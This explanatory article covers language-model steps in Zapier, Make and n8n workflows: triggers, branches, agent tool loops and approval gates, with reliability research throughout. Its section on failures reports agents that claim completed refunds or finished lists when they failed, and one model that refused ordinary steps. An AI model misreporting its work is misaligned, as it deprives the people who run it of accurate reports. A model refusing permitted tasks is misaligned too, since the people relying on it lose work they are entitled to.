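# AI steps in workflow automation platforms such as Zapier and n8n: failures, approval gates and audit trails

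## What is a workflow automation platform, and how does a workflow run?

A workflow automation platform is software that connects other applications, so that an event in one causes actions in others without anyone copying data by hand. For example, a new row in a spreadsheet can send a text message, or a paid invoice can update a customer record. Users set this up by picking applications from menus and filling in boxes, usually without writing code. The result is a workflow, a stored chain of steps that the platform runs automatically every time the starting event occurs. Users have recently begun adding language models to these chains. A model in a workflow depends on the same triggers, stored keys and logs as every other step, and these are easiest to see in a workflow without a model.

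Zapier, Make and n8n are three widely used platforms. Zapier is the oldest. Wade Foster, Bryan Helmig and Mike Knoop started it in Columbia, Missouri, in 2011, according to the founders in *Zapier*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, but the company's newsroom page gives the year as 2012. In June 2026, that page claimed more than 3.4 million businesses as users and more than 25 million Zaps, Zapier's name for workflows. The company's counts of connected applications differ. Zapier (2025) claimed 8,000+ in a September press release, while the newsroom page gives both "over 9,000 apps" and "nearly 8,000 partners" without explaining the difference.

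Make began in Prague as Integromat. A Czech systems integrator built it while consulting for large companies such as banks, and launched it as a product in 2016, according to *Make*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The software company Celonis bought it in 2020 and relaunched it as Make a year and a half later, according to Make's announcement at the time. Make (2023) claimed 448,612 new users, 3.2 billion runs and more than 1,300 connected applications for 2022.

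Jan Oberhauser, a programmer with a background in film effects, founded the Berlin-based company n8n in 2019. Outside estimates of its user numbers differ widely. Germany Trade & Invest's *Berlin AI Start Up Becomes Next German Unicorn* (2025) cites 230,000 active users, including Delivery Hero and Stepstone. Sacra's *n8n* puts the free edition alone at 1.7 million monthly active builders by late 2025. The two figures almost certainly count different things, and neither comes from n8n's own pages.

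Zapier and Make are hosted services, which means the vendor runs the software on its servers and customers log in through a browser. n8n can be hosted by the vendor or by the customer. According to n8n, the company handles installation, hosting and maintenance for n8n Cloud customers, while a firm that self-hosts must do all three itself, which takes technical skill. In return, the firm controls the deployment. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, a study of public n8n workflows, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) name control over data as the main contrast with Zapier. For example, a shop that pays refunds through a hosted service stores customers' names, order details and the keys to its payment account with the vendor. If the shop self-hosts, it keeps them on its own server and is responsible for patching that server.

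### One run, from event to log

A run is one execution of a workflow, from the event that starts it, called the trigger, to its last step. Platforms detect triggers in two ways.

The first is polling. The platform requests the latest records from the application at regular intervals and compares their ID numbers with those it has already received. Suppose one poll returns form entries 501, 502 and 503, and the next returns 502, 503 and 504. Only 504 is new, so one run starts. Most Zapier triggers work like this, according to Zapier's *How Zap triggers work*, and the interval depends on the customer's plan: 15 minutes on Free, 2 on Professional, and 1 on Team and Enterprise. A new record may wait that long before its run starts. Records that existed before someone switched the workflow on never start a run.

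The other way is a webhook, a web address where the workflow receives data from outside. The sending application delivers each new record to that address as soon as the record exists, and the run starts at once. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, an n8n webhook also runs the workflow's steps when its address receives a request. On Zapier, the application's API (the set of requests it accepts from other programs) determines which method a trigger uses, so the person building the workflow cannot choose.

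With either kind of trigger, a workflow can restart itself repeatedly if it writes to the place the trigger watches. Each new entry starts another run, which writes another entry. Zapier's example is a workflow that watches a message thread and posts automatic replies to the same thread, which can loop without end.

The trigger passes its data to the next step as named fields. A form entry might arrive as order_number: 20417 and amount: 48.00. The person building a later step chooses which field goes into which box, which Zapier calls mapping. In a spreadsheet, the column headers serve as the field names. Zapier's *Work with Google Sheets in Zaps* says they "tell Zapier where to send or receive data from". Other platforms work similarly but use different terms. n8n calls the steps nodes and keeps the whole workflow in a text file that lists each node, its settings and its connections to other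 nodes. Make's *Polling triggers* uses the term "bundles" for the packets of data that pass from step to step.

Builders set up the mapping using a test record, a real recent entry that the platform fetches from the application, though some applications return only generic sample data. Zapier warns that the test record may not look like the data that arrives later.

Next, the workflow applies its conditions. A filter lets a run continue or stops it, while a branch sends it down one route or another. Zapier's version of branching, Paths, gives each branch its own rule, and the rules don't have to be mutually exclusive. Zapier's *Use conditional logic to filter and split your Classic Zaps* notes that "one, some, all, or none of your branches can run". A builder who wants exactly one outcome per request has to write rules that cover every case without overlapping, or use the fallback setting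 for the last branch, which handles requests that match none of the other rules.

The workflow then runs an action, a step that does something in an application, such as sending a message or making a payment, through a request to that application's API. The request needs a credential, a stored key or token that lets the platform act in the account. The builder logs in once, and the platform keeps the access. Zapier keeps it until the authorisation expires, someone revokes it or the login details change, and the same connection works for all of that application's triggers and actions. So an employee who connects the payment account to look up transactions can also build a Zap that issues refunds, without logging in again, if the integration offers that action.

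Finally, the platform logs the run. According to Zapier's developer documentation, its history shows each step's input and output data, error messages, and the number of tasks used. A task is one successfully completed action. When an account reaches its plan's task limit, Zapier puts its further runs on hold.

### The refund workflow without AI

Take a shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a month by email. An email can put the order number anywhere, or leave it out, and the rules above need a value in a known field. The shop therefore replaces the mailbox with a web form that has three compulsory boxes: order number, email address and sum claimed. It also writes down its policy. It pays if the order exists, is under 30 days old and the sum claimed matches the sum paid. The workflow then has these steps:

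1. Trigger: the form sends its three fields to a webhook.
2. Search: the workflow looks up the order number in the shop's order system. If it finds nothing, it carries on with an empty result.
3. Calculation: it works out the order's age in days and the difference between the sum claimed and the sum paid.
4. Branch: if all three conditions hold, the run takes the pay branch. Everything else goes to the refuse branch.
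5. Pay branch: one action refunds the sum through the payment application, and a second emails a confirmation.
6. Refuse branch: one action emails a refusal that states the policy.

Here is one request on its way through, from a customer who paid $48.00 eleven days ago.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The submitted form | Order 20417, customer's address, 48.00 |
| Search | 20417 | Order date, sum paid: 48.00 |
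| Calculation | Order date, both sums | Age: 11 days; difference: 0 |
| Branch | Order found, 11, 0 | Pay branch |
| Refund | Order 20417, 48.00 | Payment reference |
| Email | Address, payment reference | Sent message |

The advantage of this design is that the same input always takes the same path. The input includes the form, the date and whatever the order system holds at that moment, so the same form can be approved on day 29 and refused on day 31. There are only five cases to test. Either the order does not exist, or it exists and the two remaining conditions give four combinations. Exactly one of the five results in a payment. The shop can test them all in an afternoon, along with an order that is exactly 30 days old (refused, since 30 is not under 30), and know how the rule will treat later requests.

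### How a fixed workflow fails

The tests cannot cover later changes in the applications that the workflow connects. Credentials, for example, commonly stop working because a token expires, an employee changes a password, or the application ends old sessions as a matter of policy. Until September 2025, Zapier responded to a failed renewal by retrying the step, in some cases indefinitely. Now, when the application refuses a renewal, Zapier in most cases marks the connection as stale and emails the user (Zapier, 2025). Triggers that poll through that connection then skip their polls, and a run that reaches an action using it goes on hold. The shop keeps receiving forms, but its customers get no reply. According to Zapier's *How to troubleshoot held Zap or step runs*, Zapier stores the data of held runs, and the shop can replay them after reconnecting.

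If the payment service is down, it returns a server error and the run stops with the status "errored". On Zapier's Pro plan and above, customers can turn on Autoreplay, which retries the failed step immediately and then a few more times. Zapier then marks the run as errored only if every attempt fails. Retrying is riskier for a payment than for a lookup. If the payment service takes too long to respond, the step times out, but the payment may already have gone through. A retry can then pay a second time, unless the service recognises the repeated request.

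Zapier also switches off a Zap if 95% of its runs over the last seven days ended in errors, according to its troubleshooting guide. That threshold is high for a workflow like this one. At a thousand requests a month, or about 233 a week, some 222 would have to fail within a week. If the policy refuses at least one request in ten and those refusals go out normally, the pay branch can fail on every request and the Zap will stay on, because the error rate can't exceed 90%. A better safeguard is a custom error handler, an alternative set of steps that runs when a step fails and could, for example, alert a member of staff.

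Changed field names break the mapping. If the supplier of the order system renames the field for the sum paid, a later step that requires that field will "error every time", as Zapier warns the developers who maintain such connections. That failure is visible, but spreadsheet errors can be harder to notice. If someone renames a column, the mapped field disappears from the Zap editor, which flags the gap, according to Zapier's *Google Sheets* help page on missing fields. Moving columns is worse because Zapier continues to send data to the original position. If a bookkeeper deletes column B from the shop's list of refunds, a sum meant for column C goes into the column that has taken its place. The spreadsheet accepts the entry, so the books are wrong from then on.

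Badly written conditions are the hardest of these to spot, because the platform is doing exactly what the builder specified. Some mistakes are plain logic: join the three conditions with OR where the policy needs AND, and the shop refunds any order that meets one of them. Others come from the fine print of the rules. The number rules listed in Zapier's *Filter and path rules in Zaps* are "greater than" and "less than", with no "equals". A builder who wants to compare two sums might reach for the text rule "exactly matches", which works letter for letter, and then 48 does not match 48.00 and an honest customer gets a refusal. (The calculation step in the refund workflow is there to avoid this: the branch can test whether the difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01.)

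A filter can also let the wrong items through when an order contains several. Suppose the shop adds a filter so that it refunds only full-price goods, and a customer returns one full-price item and one final-sale item. If all of the filter's conditions are positive, such as "contains", the run continues if even one item passes. The filter does not remove the other item, so later steps receive both, and the shop may refund both. If the builder had used a negative condition, "does not contain final sale", every item would have had to pass, and the run would have stopped.

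According to Zapier, when a run ends as "safely halted", it is usually because a search step found nothing. This status does not count as an error. If the builder forgets to let the run continue with an empty result, a customer who mistypes an order number gets no reply, because the run never reaches the refuse branch.

Even if the workflow follows the policy as written, it can refund the same order twice, because none of the three conditions excludes orders the shop has already refunded. If an impatient customer submits the form twice, the two entries get different IDs and both meet the conditions. Unless the payment application blocks the second refund, the shop pays twice, and the log records both runs as successful.

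## In what ways is a language model put into a workflow?

The shop replaced its mailbox with a form because the fixed workflow needs the order number in a known field. A language model, software that produces text in response to text, can instead read the email and copy the order number into such a field. Builders also give models larger jobs. Zapier describes a spectrum with rule-based Zaps at one end, autonomous agents at the other and AI-powered steps in the middle. The closer a workflow is to the agent end, the more the model decides during a run instead of the builder deciding in advance.

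Most ways of putting a language model into a workflow involve either a model step or an agent step. A model step sends text to a language model and passes the answer along a path set by the workflow's builder. In an agent step, the model chooses which operations to run, with what inputs and in what order.

### Model steps

Drafting text gives the model the least to decide. The workflow sends it a prompt, which combines the builder's instructions with fields from earlier steps, and gets text back. On Zapier, the step for this is called AI by Zapier, and the builder either writes a prompt or starts from a template for summarising, writing, classifying or extracting. According to Zapier, the step retains nothing between runs, so when a customer sends a second email, the model has no record of the first unless the builder includes it in the prompt.

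The builder still decides who gets the text and whether anyone reads it first. Tang and colleagues describe a public n8n template that checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts the new messages and uses a model to write a reply suited to each category. The last step saves the reply as a draft, so a person has to open it and press send. If the builder replaces that step with one that sends email, the reply goes straight to the customer.

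Extracting fields is more demanding, because later steps act on the result. A step that looks up an order can't use a paragraph of prose, so the builder asks for structured output, an answer constrained to named fields. On Zapier, the builder gives each output field a name and a type, and can mark it as required. An email might yield an `order_number` of 20417 and an `amount_claimed` of 48.00, which later steps can map like fields from a form. If the builder defines no fields, the whole answer arrives as one block.

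Here the builder defines the fields and what the workflow does with them, and the model fills in the values, which can affect the path a run takes. In an invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues examined, a model extracts the supplier and the amounts from the text of an uploaded invoice. Ordinary code then cleans up the output, checks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database and sets a field called next_action, which determines the branch. The model doesn't choose the branch directly, but a misread amount can still cause the code to select the wrong one.

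A language model can choose which branch of a workflow an item follows. *Text Classifier*, n8n's page on its step for this, explains that the builder lists categories, each with a name and a description, and that each category becomes a branch. The model picks one category per item unless the builder allows several, in which case a copy of the item goes down each matching branch. The model can't add a branch. By default the step drops any item that fits none of the categories, so a builder who wants a person to see those items has to switch on an extra branch called Other. Zapier's guide to Paths gives an example in which an AI step classifies a support ticket and a Paths step then reads the result.

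Some messages have no single right category. *Human-in-the-loop in AI workflows* (John, 2025), a guide on Zapier's site, gives the example of a customer who writes that an invoice is wrong and needs fixing at once. This could be a billing dispute, a refund request or a technical issue, and a better model would not resolve the ambiguity, because the message doesn't contain enough information. n8n can attach a score between 0 and 1 to each category, but its documentation warns that the scores are the model's estimates and can change between runs.

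### The refund workflow with three model steps

The shop can use a model to sort the messages in its mailbox, extract details from them and write replies. Suppose a customer writes: "The kettle I bought from you last week leaks. It was order 20417 and I paid $48. Can I have my money back?"

| Step | Kind | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed | New email | Sender's address, text |
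| Sort | Model | Text | Refund request |
| Extract | Model | Text | Order 20417, sum claimed: 48.00 |
| Search, calculation, branch | Fixed | 20417, 48.00 | Pay branch |
| Refund | Fixed | Order 20417, 48.00 | Payment reference |
| Write reply | Model | Customer's email, outcome, payment reference | Text of the reply |
| Email | Fixed | Sender's address, text of the reply | Sent message |

The same three conditions still decide whether the shop pays, and one email can cause at most one refund. The reply goes to the address the trigger supplied, whatever the model writes. The model writes the reply after the payment decision, so its wording can't cause a payment, but it could promise the customer something the shop never intended.

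Free-form email also allows cases that the form ruled out. Messages that aren't refund requests need a separate branch, perhaps to a staff inbox. Customers will also leave out the order number or the sum, which were required fields on the form. The shop could add a branch that replies with a fixed request for the missing detail, but the customer's answer then starts a new run. If that answer is just "20417", with no earlier message quoted below it, the sorting step has almost no information for classifying it.

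The model steps cost extra too. Zapier sets new AI steps to its Premium tier, which uses five tasks per run, while the Standard tier uses one. If all 1,000 requests pass through all three model steps, those steps use 15,000 tasks a month on the default setting and 3,000 on Standard, not counting the refunds and emails.

### Inside an agent step

An agent step gives the model a set of tools, operations that it can request, such as looking up an order or sending a message. n8n's *AI Agent* tells the builder to connect a chat model and at least one tool. The step can have four kinds of component, according to n8n's *Tools Agent*:

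- The chat model produces the answers. Builders can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, among others.
- Memory holds the earlier messages of a conversation, and only for the current session. A workflow that handles one email per run can do without it.
- The tools do the work. n8n lists more than 100, including the payment service Stripe, the shop software Shopify, Gmail, and a tool that runs another n8n workflow.
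- An output parser, which is optional, forces the final answer into named fields so that later steps can read it.

The builder also writes a system message, standing instructions that the model receives before the input. For the shop, this is where the refund policy would go. A run of the step then works as a loop:

1. n8n sends the chat model the system message, the customer's email and a description of each tool, including the inputs it accepts.
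2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to carry out a named operation with given inputs.
3. If it is a tool call, n8n executes the operation in the connected application.
4. n8n sends the result back to the model, which again returns a tool call or a final answer.
5. The loop ends with a final answer, or when the model reaches its maximum number of iterations, which is 10 unless the builder changes it.

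TanStack, a software library for web developers, documents the same loop and calls it "the agentic cycle". In both n8n and TanStack, the model produces only the tool's name and inputs, and other software runs the tool, so the platform can hold a call before it runs. In n8n, the builder can require a person's approval for a particular tool. If the person refuses, n8n reports the refusal to the model, which continues from there.

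The builder also controls which inputs the model fills in. In n8n, the expression $fromAI() lets the model fill in a field in a tool's settings, as n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls* describes. Every other field keeps the value the builder gave it. For example, a builder could let the model write a reply but take the recipient's address from the trigger.

### The refund job as one agent step

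The shop could now reduce its workflow to an email trigger and one agent step with three tools: look up an order, refund an order, and send a reply. For the kettle, the model might call the lookup tool with 20417 and get back the order date and the sum paid. It might then call the refund tool with 20417 and 48.00, call the reply tool with a short message, and give a final answer that records the outcome. That takes four of the 10 turns allowed. The customer gets the same refund and much the same email as before, but the model has made decisions that the builder used to make.

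| Question | Three model steps | One agent step |
|---|---|---|
| Which order, and what sum? | Model fills two fields | Model fills the tools' inputs |
| Is the order under 30 days old, and do the sums match? | Calculation and branch | Model, from the policy in the system message |
| Does the lookup come before the refund? | Always | If the model calls the tools in that order |
| How many refunds in one run? | One at most | As many as the model requests before the step ends |
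| Who gets the reply? | The sender | The sender, if the builder fixed that box |

The biggest change is in how the refund policy is enforced. The fixed branch compares the order's age with the limit, so it always blocks a refund on a 31-day-old order. When an agent step replaces it, the policy is only a sentence in the model's instructions, and the refund tool works even if the model hasn't applied the policy.

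A builder can keep the agent but move that decision into fixed steps. n8n lets one workflow serve as a tool for another, so the shop could build a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, then runs the search, checks the three conditions and makes the payment in a fixed sequence. The model could call the tool for any order, but the tool would issue a refund only if the three conditions were met.

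Zapier's equivalent is an AI by Zapier step with tools added. The model chooses during the run which tools to call and how often. According to Zapier, the builder has four options for each of a tool's input fields: set a value, let the model choose from a list, let the model write the value, or exclude the field. In the shop's refund tool, the builder could set the currency and let the model choose the reason from a list. A set value can also come from an earlier step. If the shop extracts the order number and looks up the order before the agent step, it can fix the refund at the amount paid.

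Zapier also caps the cost of a run by pausing the step and requesting a decision at 75 tasks, a limit the builder can raise to 500. Approval for individual tools is off by default, so a refund tool issues refunds without approval until someone turns the setting on.

Zapier used to sell agents as a separate product, which customers could not combine with filters and branches. It is now moving them into the Zap editor, where a single Zap can hold agent steps, model steps and fixed steps. When a customer moves an agent, it becomes a trigger and one AI step that contains all its tools. Zapier suggests that customers then move individual tool calls into separate steps themselves for more precise control.

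### Assistants that call the platform from outside

In the arrangements so far, a trigger starts the run and the workflow calls the model. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can instead call actions on an automation platform while a person chats with it. IBM describes MCP as an open protocol that standardises how language models connect to other applications, tools and data sources. A shop employee could type "refund order 20417 and tell the customer", and the assistant could do both without a stored workflow.

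The settings determine how much the user decides in advance. Most new Zapier MCP servers start in agentic mode, in which Zapier enables actions for the applications the user has already connected, and the assistant can find and enable more as requests come up. On some accounts it can also write code for an action that Zapier doesn't offer. If an employee has connected the payment account, the assistant may therefore be able to issue refunds. The assistant asks before its first tool run, but Zapier's quickstart guide recommends approving the whole session to avoid a prompt on every action.

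The alternative is managed mode, in which the user picks the actions on Zapier's website and can lock field values. The assistant can't enable other actions.

n8n lets a connected assistant start whole workflows. Someone has to turn MCP on for the n8n installation and then for each workflow, according to n8n. An assistant that starts the shop's refund workflow this way supplies the input, and the builder's path does the rest. n8n does not set permissions separately for each assistant, however, so every connected one can see every workflow that the shop has enabled for any of them. Since version 2.13.0, assistants can also build and edit workflows through the same connection.

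### Models that build the workflow

A model that builds a workflow makes more decisions than a model in any single step, but it makes them before the run starts. Zapier's Copilot suggests a trigger and actions from a plain-language description. n8n's *Use AI Workflow Builder* describes a similar feature that selects, places and configures the nodes. n8n Assistant, a chat-based agent, can also test a workflow, help fix its errors and publish it. In *Zapier AI*, the company's own feature guide, Spector (2026) describes outside assistants that write a Zap as code through MCP, which Zapier then runs whenever the trigger fires.

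The result is an ordinary workflow that people can open, test and edit. Suppose the shop wants to refund orders "up to a month old", meaning 30 days, and the model sets the limit at 31. Every run will apply the 31-day limit, and a test with a 31-day-old order will expose the mistake. The same test on an agent step would show only what the model did that time. Spector similarly argues that a Zap is more reliable than an agent that does the job from scratch each time. That is plausible for a Zap made of fixed steps, but the guide gives no error rates for either. It also cites a figure from Zapier's own research, that AI accounts for only 18% of workflow steps among "leading adopters", but doesn't define that group.

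A model may also continue building the workflow after it goes live. Spector writes that Zapier can find and repair faults in a Zap on its own, but asks for approval when a change is high-risk or it has low confidence in the change. Customers can also choose to approve every repair. If an AI step does the same thing on every run, Zapier offers to replace it with a fixed, non-AI step.

### What builders publish

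The best evidence on how builders combine these arrangements comes from Tang and colleagues, who analysed 6,003 workflows from n8n's public template library. They kept templates with at least one language-model component and two working steps, and removed duplicates. The remaining templates average about 17 working steps. The researchers read the workflow files but did not run them, so they could not see the models' output or whether a backup branch ever ran. Public templates are often tutorials or demonstrations, so companies' private workflows may look different.

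The researchers used a DeepSeek model to label each workflow with the one main task its language model performed. These labels matched the researchers' own on 192 of 200 workflows checked by hand. Text generation was the main task in 31.12% of workflows, followed by information extraction (18.34%), planning or agentic execution (16.64%) and classification (9.68%). Because each workflow gets only one label, these figures understate how often models do secondary tasks. The shop's email workflow, for example, sorts, extracts and writes, but would count only once.

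Only 23.27% of the workflows run in a strict line. Another 22.32% branch and merge, 18.92% contain loops that the builder drew between steps (not counting the tool loop inside an agent step), and 18.74% consist of several separate parts. The most common arrangement, found in 27.11% of cases, has a logic step before the model and another after it. These logic steps don't always check the model's answer, because the category includes steps that only rename fields or merge data. Safeguards are rarer. Error handling that the researchers could trace to a model's output appears in 684 workflows, and 167 have a human approval step before an action.

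The study doesn't show exactly how many agents have tools. It counts 8,849 combinations of AI components, of which 37.12% consist of a chat model alone and 20.48% of a chat model with an output parser. The three reported combinations of a chat model with tools add up to 19.36%, but the total also includes document search components that have nothing to do with agents.

The connections between components give a better estimate. The researchers found 4,988 links from an agent to a chat model and 3,435 from an agent to a tool. If each agent has one chat model, at most 69% of the agents can have a tool, and fewer if some have several tools. The remaining agents have no tools to choose from, so they work as model steps even though n8n calls them agents. n8n's documentation now requires each agent to have at least one tool.

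## How do failures change when a step is a language model?

A step without a model usually fails with an error that the shop can find in the log, but a model step can finish normally and pass on a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 20417, and the model that extracts the details returns 20471. The answer has the right field name and the right type, so the platform records the step as successful. If order 20471 was also for a $48.00 kettle, bought nine days ago, all three refund conditions hold. The shop pays the wrong customer, and the run log shows no error.

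In a silent failure, a workflow finishes without reporting an error but produces the wrong result. This can also happen in workflows without a language model. For example, after a bookkeeper deletes a spreadsheet column, a workflow may enter amounts in the wrong column. That error repeats on every run, so a single test entry can reveal it. A model might misread only one email in fifty, and tests on the other forty-nine would miss the error.

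Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public test, in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. The test compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct result. Agents failed 1,730 conversations. In 45–48% of the airline and retail failures, the agent reported a completed action, such as a refund or a return, that the database did not contain. In retail, agents failed 895 of 4,029 conversations, so roughly one retail conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success.

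The rate depends heavily on the model. False claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning tended to explain why the action must have worked without checking whether it had. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. Advani treats the link between independent checking and fewer false claims as a hypothesis, because only one domain in the test allowed such checking.

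Silent failures also occur outside customer service. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed 3D parts with engineering software. Working in a single pass, they declared 153 of 156 attempts finished. In 22 attempts, the agent declared the part finished and it displayed properly, but the part failed at least one check of whether it was the right one.

### Wrong answers in the refund workflow

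Malformed output is the easiest fault to notice. If the extraction step returns a sentence where the workflow expects named fields, the search has no order number and usually stops with an error. The outcome is worse if later code accepts the malformed answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents faults in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on models from eight providers. One job read the model's answer by line position. The model occasionally left out a line, which moved every later field up by one, and users received messages with a separator in place of the title.

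Structured output prevents this fault because each value has a field name, but it guarantees only the form of the answer. If the builder marks the order number as required and the customer left it out, the model may fill the field with a phone number from the signature or an invented number. The search then usually finds nothing, and an honest customer gets a refusal. The same happens if a customer mentions $48.00 for the kettle and $6.00 for return postage, and the model adds them.

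A wrong category sends the request down the wrong branch. If a customer writes "The kettle leaks, what now?", the sorting step might label it a technical question. The customer gets advice on seals, the run ends successfully, and the workflow never checks the refund conditions.

A model can also treat an error message as content. In Wu's system, a nightly job that summarised notes sent a request with an invalid character and received "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" in response. A logging mistake stored that text with the material for the next model step. The model then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Similarly, if the shop's order system returned an error page as ordinary text, the step that writes replies might tell the customer that the order does not exist.

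An agent step can also fail by choosing the wrong tool or using a tool incorrectly. If a customer asks to exchange a kettle but the agent has only lookup, refund and reply tools, it may refund the kettle instead. It may also refund a whole order when the customer returned one item. In Wu's system, an agent mistakenly saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the software reserved for a control file. The note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a code that the system removed before sending. The user got no visible reply for 13 hours, although each component was working as designed.

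In eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 silent incidents that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests passed throughout most of them, and a person reading the output discovered about 70%. These figures describe one system with one operator, who classified the incidents with the help of an AI assistant. They include only failures that went unnoticed at first, so they can't show how common silent failures are. Wu classed only four of the 22 as cases where the system turned an error or stray text into a convincing false message. The 60-day incident was a failed backup that did not involve a model.

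### The same email, different answers

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. It chooses each next word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, because the provider's server processes many requests together. The number of requests can change the order in which the server adds up numbers, which produces tiny rounding differences. These can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and a single different word may change everything it writes afterward.

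Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general assistant tasks five times each, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

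Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a task without changing its meaning also affected success, much more for some models than others. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. The customer-service result is based on only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in many of the original 50. An AI model also checked for broken rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, though the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

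An average success rate doesn't show whether failures come from particular kinds of email or from chance. Suppose two agents are both right 90% of the time. The first always handles nine kinds of email correctly and always fails on a tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every email. If the shop runs each email five times, the first agent gets all five runs right for 90% of emails, and the second does so for about 59% (0.9⁵). The shop can find the first agent's weakness by testing each kind of email once, then route the failing kind to a person. This doesn't work for the second agent because it can fail on any email.

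Researchers therefore report the chance that all of k runs succeed, often written pass^k. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) applies this to variations of a task instead of exact repeats. Its test has 33 types of task in ServiceNow, software that companies use for IT support and other internal services. Each type has 10 versions with different records and values. If an agent succeeds on eight of the 10 versions, the chance that it succeeds on all of three versions picked at random is 47%, because only 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no failures. Testing variations is closer to the shop's situation, because customers rarely send identical emails but send many that differ only in the order and the wording.

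### How errors add up

Suppose each of the three model steps in the refund workflow is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%. The workflow would make at least one error on about 59 of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests, compared with about 20 if it had only one model step.

In practice, errors are probably correlated. An email with two order numbers and no clear question can confuse the sorting, the extraction and the reply, especially if the same model does all three. The total stays at 60 step errors a month, 20 from each step, but they fall on a different number of requests:

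| How the errors fall | Requests with at least one error |
|---|---|
| All three steps fail on the same emails | 20 |
| Errors are independent | 59 |
| No email causes more than one error | 60 |

Correlation between errors can reduce the number of affected requests, but it also makes a second model less useful as a check on the first, because both may misread the same email in the same way. Errors can also be correlated over time. If a change to the model makes it misread a common email format, a long-run average of 59 a month could mean 10 in most months and several hundred in one.

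Most of these errors won't cause a wrong payment. Sorting errors mainly cause delays or irrelevant replies, and errors in the final text leave the payment unchanged. An extraction error causes a wrong payment only if the wrong values happen to meet all three conditions. This assumes honest customers, since someone who writes an email to mislead the model can choose values that meet them.

### Results on business tasks

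Zapier's *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work across several business applications. It simulates companies with 47 applications and sets tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent receives one request and must find the right operations itself, without asking questions. A program then checks the data left in the applications and gives no partial credit.

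In one example, the agent must record a sale to Meridian Corp and notify the right team. The records contain three companies with similar names and two exchange rates with different dates, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. The agent fails if it updates the wrong company or also emails a team that should not be notified.

In April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By late 2026, the top score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* was 56.32%, at $1.69 per task. Zapier reports that the best results by department ranged from 43.33% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, with support at 46%.

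Similar agents score higher on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent version of the test that gives credit for each objective completed without breaking a rule. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%, and it completes 94% of objectives if rule violations are ignored. An agent can meet this many objectives and still fail many tasks, partly because each added objective is another chance to fail the task. The Meridian task has six conditions, and an agent with an independent 94% chance of meeting each one would meet all six 69% of the time.

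Zapier deliberately made the tasks difficult by basing them on the kinds of workflow that had drawn negative feedback from users of its agents, then adding misleading records and extra rules. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 1.5% on the main test, scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. The refund job is closer to the simple set, but a 3% failure rate would still mean 30 failures a month.

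The agents often failed silently here too. In the April results, Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Zapier's leaderboard still cites this analysis and gives no equivalent for the newer models. In one common pattern, an agent with a list to process, such as 12 emails, would handle some of them and then report that it had finished.

Shepard and Salimans report that overall scores on AutomationBench typically vary by less than 1% between runs. This is weak evidence of consistency on individual tasks, because an agent can get the same overall score while succeeding on different tasks each time.

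*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate business software through its screens, as a person would. The best agent completed 3.8% of the workflows. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised scores by about 8 percentage points across four models, so results often varied between runs. Extra attempts are less useful for refunds, because a failed attempt may already have sent money.

### When the provider changes the model

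A workflow's behaviour can also change when nobody has edited it. If the builder selected a specific version of a model, the step works until the provider retires that version, and then it typically returns an error. If the builder selected a general name that the provider points to its newest version, the step keeps running, but the provider decides when to switch it to a different model.

The new model can have the same average accuracy as the old one and still fail on requests that used to work. In the April AutomationBench results, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.9% and 9.6%. Yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved, and Opus failed 70% of those that Gemini solved. These models come from different companies, so two versions of one model may overlap more in the tasks they solve. The shop would still need to repeat its tests after an update.

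A small test set won't reliably detect a moderate decline. If the error rate on extraction rises from 2% to 5%, a set of 50 old emails would on average produce one error before the update and two or three after it. The shop could easily mistake that difference for chance, but the same rise would mean about 30 more errors in 1,000 requests.

A model may also refuse ordinary work. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safety filter refused steps in some tasks, and Zapier had Claude Opus 5 complete those steps. Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks, or about 40%. A workflow without a backup model would have stopped or returned a refusal as its answer. With a backup, the builder has to test both models because they have different weaknesses.

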